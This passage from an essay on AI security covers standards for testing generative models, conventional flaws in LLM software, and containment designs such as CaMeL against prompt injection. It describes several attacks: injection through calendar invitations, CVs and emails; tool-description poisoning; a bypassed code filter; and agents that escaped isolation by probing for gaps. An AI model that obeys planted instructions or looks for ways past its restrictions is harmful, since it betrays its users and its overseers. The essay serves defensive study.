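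NIST's guidance is voluntary too. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues names attacks and describes defences, but sets no level that a product must reach. In December 2025 NIST also issued a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Companies can use such a document to decide which questions to ask and as a benchmark in contracts, but it doesn't specify how many successful attacks are too many.

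### China's pass mark

China sets numerical requirements in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But it supports the official registration that Chinese rules require of services that can influence public opinion, so providers of those services have a strong reason to comply.

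The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, updated at least monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The risks include subversion of the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and, for services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content. A second test uses at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. The 5% limit keeps providers from fixing unsafe answers by making the model refuse everything.

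A fixed pass mark makes results easy to compare, but it is fairly crude. A service whose true rate is 89% would still reach 90% in about one in six tests of 1,000 questions. The average can also hide a complete failure in one category. The question bank may contain as few as 20 questions on breaches of personal information rights, so a test using a random half of the bank would include about ten. A service could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point.

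The test questions come from a question bank rather than from an attacker who adapts. Providers must separately monitor for injection attacks and other malicious inputs, but the standard sets no pass mark for resisting them. They must also inspect models regularly for backdoors and treat any they find, for instance by fine-tuning or unlearning. Existing tools can find some backdoors but can't rule out others, so a record of regular inspection is better evidence of diligence than of a model free of backdoors.

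The checks on training data have similar limits. Inspectors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Inspectors might also miss a poisoned document they read, because they look for illegal or undesirable content, and a document that trains a model to answer a trigger with gibberish needn't contain any.

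The Chinese standard is more specific than the European texts about getting repairs to users. When a provider finds a security flaw in a model that runs on people's own devices, it must repair the flaw promptly, for example by issuing a patch. It must also repeatedly remind users who have missed major updates for a long time. After an important update, the provider must reassess the model's safety.

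The many organisations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei, and a company in Zhou Hongyi's 360 group, so large firms can probably meet its requirements. CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

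## How much of AI security is ordinary security

If a shop rents a well-tested model and connects it to a badly protected order database, an attacker will probably go for the database. People who regard AI security as ordinary security emphasize cases like this. They add that classical security has dealt with unfixable flaws for decades, and that a team can protect a system without repairing the unreliable part of it. These objections address the strong form of the argument, which claims that classical methods fail for AI.

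### Conventional flaws in AI products

In 2025 China held its first public test of large-model products. The testers found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models. The other 104, or 37%, were of kinds that also occur in other software.

The split depends on how we classify mixed cases. If a planted sentence makes an assistant write a command that deletes orders, the model's behaviour is specific to AI, but the program that runs the command unchecked has an ordinary fault. People invited to attack an AI product also tend to try the AI first, so we can't infer from the 63% which flaws criminals would use.

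Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classified 529 vulnerabilities by cause, all reported between January 2023 and October 2024. They were found in 75 projects that make software for preparing data, training and running language models, or building applications that use those models.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor control of files, memory, connections and other resources | 242 | 45.7% |
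| Untrusted text that ends up as a command or as code | 133 | 25.1% |
| Missing or faulty permission checks | 65 | 12.3% |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 | 2.6% |
| Other | 75 | 14.2% |

Most of these would be familiar to an engineer who had never seen a language model. In 130 cases, an attacker could point the program to a file outside the folder it was supposed to stay in. Lunary, a tool for monitoring AI applications, had the same fault as the furniture shop's invoice page. A user from one organisation could edit another organisation's data by changing an identifier in a request.

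Only 28 of the 529, about 5%, arose because a program trusted what a model had written. One was in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, which ran model-written Python code without checking it. The developers first blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but somebody then found an attack that needed no underscores.

Conventional flaws can also be hard to fix. Of the 300 vulnerabilities that had a fix, 24 had a fix that failed, and these failed fixes led to 34 more vulnerabilities. The developers of MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, corrected a check on file paths, but an attacker could still bypass it by encoding the path differently. The contrast between software that people can patch and models that they can't is therefore less clear-cut than the argument for treating AI security as a separate field implies. Still, an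 engineer who reads MLflow's code can see why the first fix failed.

Wang and colleagues chose to study the software surrounding AI models because earlier research had concentrated on jailbreaks and backdoors. They drew on vulnerability databases, bug bounties and security companies' reports about software, where learned flaws seldom appear, so the 5% is not the share of AI weaknesses that are new. They assign 42.7% of the vulnerabilities to a "model layer", which consists of the programs that train, monitor and run models and excludes the weights.

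### Open servers and model files that run code

Ollama, which CAICT criticised for accepting requests from anyone by default, is part of a wider problem. In February 2025, Chinese companies and public bodies were rushing to install DeepSeek's models on their own machines. The security company Qianxin (2025) reported from its internet-mapping service that 88.9% of privately run large models were open to anybody without a login. A stranger could use such a model, interrupt the service or delete the model's files.

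A service that maps the internet can't detect machines behind a company's firewall, so the figure presumably covers only servers that were reachable from the internet. Qianxin also sells protection against such mistakes. The OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 90%, but it is an AI-generated summary of press reports from the following month and may repeat Qianxin's number.

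*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, describes such risks as often "mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". An intruder can use up expensive computing time, copy or poison the model and, on some platforms for building agents, run any code on the machine. The remedy is a login and a firewall rule, which any security team can add and test.

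Model files are another conventional route for attack. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Opening the file runs those instructions, which can include an attacker's code. Wang and colleagues count 27 vulnerabilities from unsafe loading of this general kind, including two in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library. They conclude that developers should treat a model from elsewhere as untrusted input. A file format that holds only numbers and labels prevents this attack whatever the model has learned, but the file can still contain a backdoor in the model's weights, because the weights are numbers.

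Attackers can also compromise the libraries around a model. Companies that use several models often send their requests through a gateway, a program that passes each one to the right host. Yang and colleagues point out that if an attacker compromises a popular gateway library, the attacker's code can see every request. The shop can defend against this the same way it does for any other library it installs.

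Ordinary tools still miss many of these weaknesses, and Yang and colleagues give three reasons. The databases that scanners use to recognise software lack entries for such new programs. Scanners also need to compare version numbers, and some AI projects number their releases in ways scanners can't order. Website scanners mostly look for injection and scripting flaws, not open model servers. The laboratory is presenting its own scanner, so it has a reason to emphasise these gaps, but better catalogues and rules can close each of them.

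Fixed rules can detect whether a server runs a program version with a known flaw, but Yang and colleagues note that they can't determine whether somebody has jailbroken a model. Their scanner therefore tries many attacks and has another model judge the answers.

Tool poisoning has been described as an attack with no counterpart in traditional software. Agents often find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool comes with a description in plain language. The description goes into the prompt, so a dishonest supplier can use it to steer the agent. A malicious software library is similar in that the deployer chose to install it, but the library has to run before it does harm, whereas a tool description only has to be in the prompt.

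### Flaws that classical security never fixed

Comiter argued that AI security differs fundamentally from classical security because nobody can patch the weaknesses of AI. Classical security also has unpatchable weaknesses, and Sinha and colleagues give two examples.

Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can sometimes work out secret data from them by timing its own memory requests. Manufacturers can't just remove this feature because it accounts for a large part of a processor's speed.

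The other is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. It was designed for networks that trust each other's announcements, so a false announcement can divert traffic meant for somebody else. Too much of the internet depends on the protocol for anyone to replace it.

In both cases, engineers patch known attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out, and add protection around the weak part. Companies deal with gullible staff in a similar way. A company can't ensure that a clerk never believes a forged email from the director, but it can require a second person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

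This shows that security work doesn't have to end in a patch, but conventional software and AI still differ. Sinha and colleagues accept that most conventional vulnerabilities have a feasible fix, often a small change to the code, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI have none. Spectre is an exception among conventional vulnerabilities, but the lack of a dependable fix is normal for the part of a product that is a language model.

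The comparison with staff is also imperfect. A trick that works on a model may work on every copy of it, thousands of times a day, whereas a trick that deceives one clerk may fail on the next, who may mention the strange email to a colleague. But the shop can test its assistant with 3,000 forged emails before it starts work, which is more testing than most clerks would accept.

Unpatchable flaws do the most harm when people have already built on the systems that have them. Sinha and colleagues are fairly hopeful because AI systems are not yet tied to insecure designs the way the internet is tied to its routing protocol. David C is less hopeful. He writes that SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites whose makers had not dealt with the risk. Better habits took a decade of breaches to develop, and he fears the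 same pattern as companies put language models into most of their applications.

### One red team or two

A red team imitates attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Companies now have red teams for AI and for computer networks, drawn from separate communities with their own conferences and tools. Sinha and colleagues argue that red-teaming AI is a specialised form of red-teaming networks and that the two should merge.

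Since attackers look for the weakest point, a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating a real attacker. Ordinary security testing also has practices that AI security testing lacks: written rules about what testers may touch, realistic descriptions of who might attack and why, and an established way of reporting flaws. Network testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, so AI would be another such change.

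They concede a good deal along the way:

- AI fails in ways that people don't predict, sometimes only in rare situations, while common software flaws come from particular mistakes such as a wrong access setting.
- Testers often can't find out why a model failed, because they see only its inputs and outputs.
- Some harms, such as damage to a user's mental health, are outside what network testers usually look for and require advice from psychologists or other specialists.
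- An agent may act against its developer's intentions, in which case the software itself is the adversary. The nearest classical equivalent is a disloyal employee.

Some people want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties. They argue that AI is different in kind from software, and that testing it in the same way would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities are not different in kind even if the systems are, because an adversary takes the easiest path, whether it is labelled an AI flaw or a software flaw.

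That reply supports joint testing but not the larger claim. An attacker can exploit either ordinary software or the model, but defenders have to fix the two differently. Sinha and colleagues' own advice reflects this difference. They recommend keeping flaws secret for longer when nobody can fix them quickly, and they would list an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Their position is therefore close to the weak form of the argument.

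They also write that secure components can combine into an insecure system, and that with proper controls people can build a secure system from insecure components. This weakens the strong form of the claim more than their previous point does.

### Limiting what the model can do

Least privilege is the classical rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task requires. For a model, this mostly means limiting its tools. The furniture shop can design its order tool to take the customer's identity from her login rather than from the model's output. Then, even if the model requests somebody else's order, the tool will not return it.

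David C suggests that designers assume an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and then ask what the worst result would be. If an order tool is tied to the customer's login, the worst result is that a customer sees her own orders.

Suppose the shop's refund model may approve at most €50 per claim, and the payment program stops after 20 automatic refunds a day. In general, with a limit of $c$ per refund and $n$ refunds a day, the shop can lose at most

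$$n \times c$$

a day, here €1,000. Unlike a limit estimated from test questions, this one also holds against a fraudster with stickers, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the payment program.

A model's permissions can also depend on whose text is in its prompt. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the prompt contains text from several people, the model presumably keeps only the permissions they all have. For example, a user may read her inbox, delete messages and send email in her own name, but a stranger who writes to her may do none of this. Once the stranger's email is in the prompt, the model may summarise it for her but must not take any of those actions.

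Unlike a detector, the rule doesn't require judging whether a text is malicious, which is a great advantage. But it also makes agents less useful, because much of what people want from them consists of reading a stranger's text and acting on it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports on a solution highlighted on social media, apparently this one, whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

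### CaMeL and an email to the boss

A stricter design lets an agent act after reading a stranger's text, provided it decides on its actions before reading. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injection* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "code-then-execute" and gives CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) as an example.

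A user asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Anyone can send her a calendar invitation, so the calendar may contain planted instructions. A first model, which sees only her request, writes a short program:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
text = reader_model("format this schedule", schedule)
send_email(to="boss@company.com", body=text)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the calendar entries and stores them under the name "schedule". The first model never receives them. The second line passes them to another model, which has no tools and can only return text. If an invitation says to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, this second model may well be fooled, but it cannot forward anything. The last line sends whatever text the second model returned to the address that was in the program before the calendar entries were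 fetched.

The system guarantees that nothing in the calendar can add an action, remove one or change the recipient, even if the attacker completely controls the second model. The software running the program enforces this. Like a parameterised query, the system fixes the task before the untrusted text arrives. A system with two language models can therefore keep instructions apart from data to this extent, although neither model can do so alone.

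CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks the record against a policy before it calls a tool. If the recipient's address had come from an invitation instead of the user, CaMeL could block the email or ask her to approve it, depending on the policy.

The guarantee doesn't cover the user's own request. If she pastes in text from a hostile website, the first model reads it as part of her instructions. The attacker can still change the text of the email, so her boss may receive a false schedule or a request to approve a payment.

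The design also limits flexibility, because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. That is easy for a schedule but hard for a request such as "sort out the complaints in my inbox". Somebody also has to write the policies.

### Six designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

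| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick a different action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
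| Dual model | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name, while one without tools reads it | Falsify the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in the schedule example | Falsify the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

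One of the ten applications the group works through on paper is a furniture retailer's chatbot. A filter that admits only questions about furniture is weak, because a customer can ask about sofas and something unrelated in the same message. It is safer to compare each message with a list of approved requests and carry out the closest one. An attacker can then trigger only approved requests, but the chatbot also turns away honest customers whose questions nobody anticipated.

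To protect a recruiter from a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model score each CV. The candidate can still raise his own score, but he can't make the system reject everybody from a rival firm, because the model that reads his CV has no access to the others. They remark that he could also have raised his score by sending a particularly good-looking CV.

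The loss of usefulness is greatest for agents that write software. In the safest design considered, a second model reads outside code and documentation and passes on only a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. This is likely to block malicious instructions, but it also removes the explanations and examples that a programmer would want to read.

A common alternative is to ask the user to approve each important action. This keeps the agent flexible, but tired users approve things they shouldn't, and an email can hide stolen data in characters the screen doesn't display.

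Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that people can secure agents built for one application, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They have not proved this, but it fits the track record of defences that act on the model itself.

### Where containment runs out

Containment limits what a model can do but does little to limit what it writes. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines needs no tools, so there is almost no access to remove, but a wrong answer about side effects can still hurt somebody. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that it display only passages from the official leaflet. Every sentence would then be genuine, but the model would still choose the passages and might leave out the one that warns a patient not to take the drug.

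A daily limit doesn't help here either, because it works only for losses that add up, such as refunds. The shop can accept losing €1,000 a day in refunds, but it can't sensibly set an acceptable number of customers' addresses to give to strangers.

The other gap is in tasks that inherently need wide access. A user might tell her assistant to answer a stranger's email with whatever information he wants, based on her recent messages. The model has to read both his email and her private messages, then send him the result. Suppose his email contains a hidden request for the confidential figures from an unannounced merger. The assistant sends him the figures, even though it takes only the actions she asked for and writes only to the person she named. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because the leak is in the contents of a reply she authorised. She can check the draft, drop the task or accept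 the risk.

Containment also depends on ordinary software, which has the flaws that Wang and colleagues counted. EchoLeak got past Copilot's list of approved image sites, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. A gap in a restriction matters more when the contained part can look for it, as those agents did and a processor with the Spectre flaw does not. Anyone who relies on containment therefore needs more ordinary security than before, and has to test it against the agent as well as outsiders.
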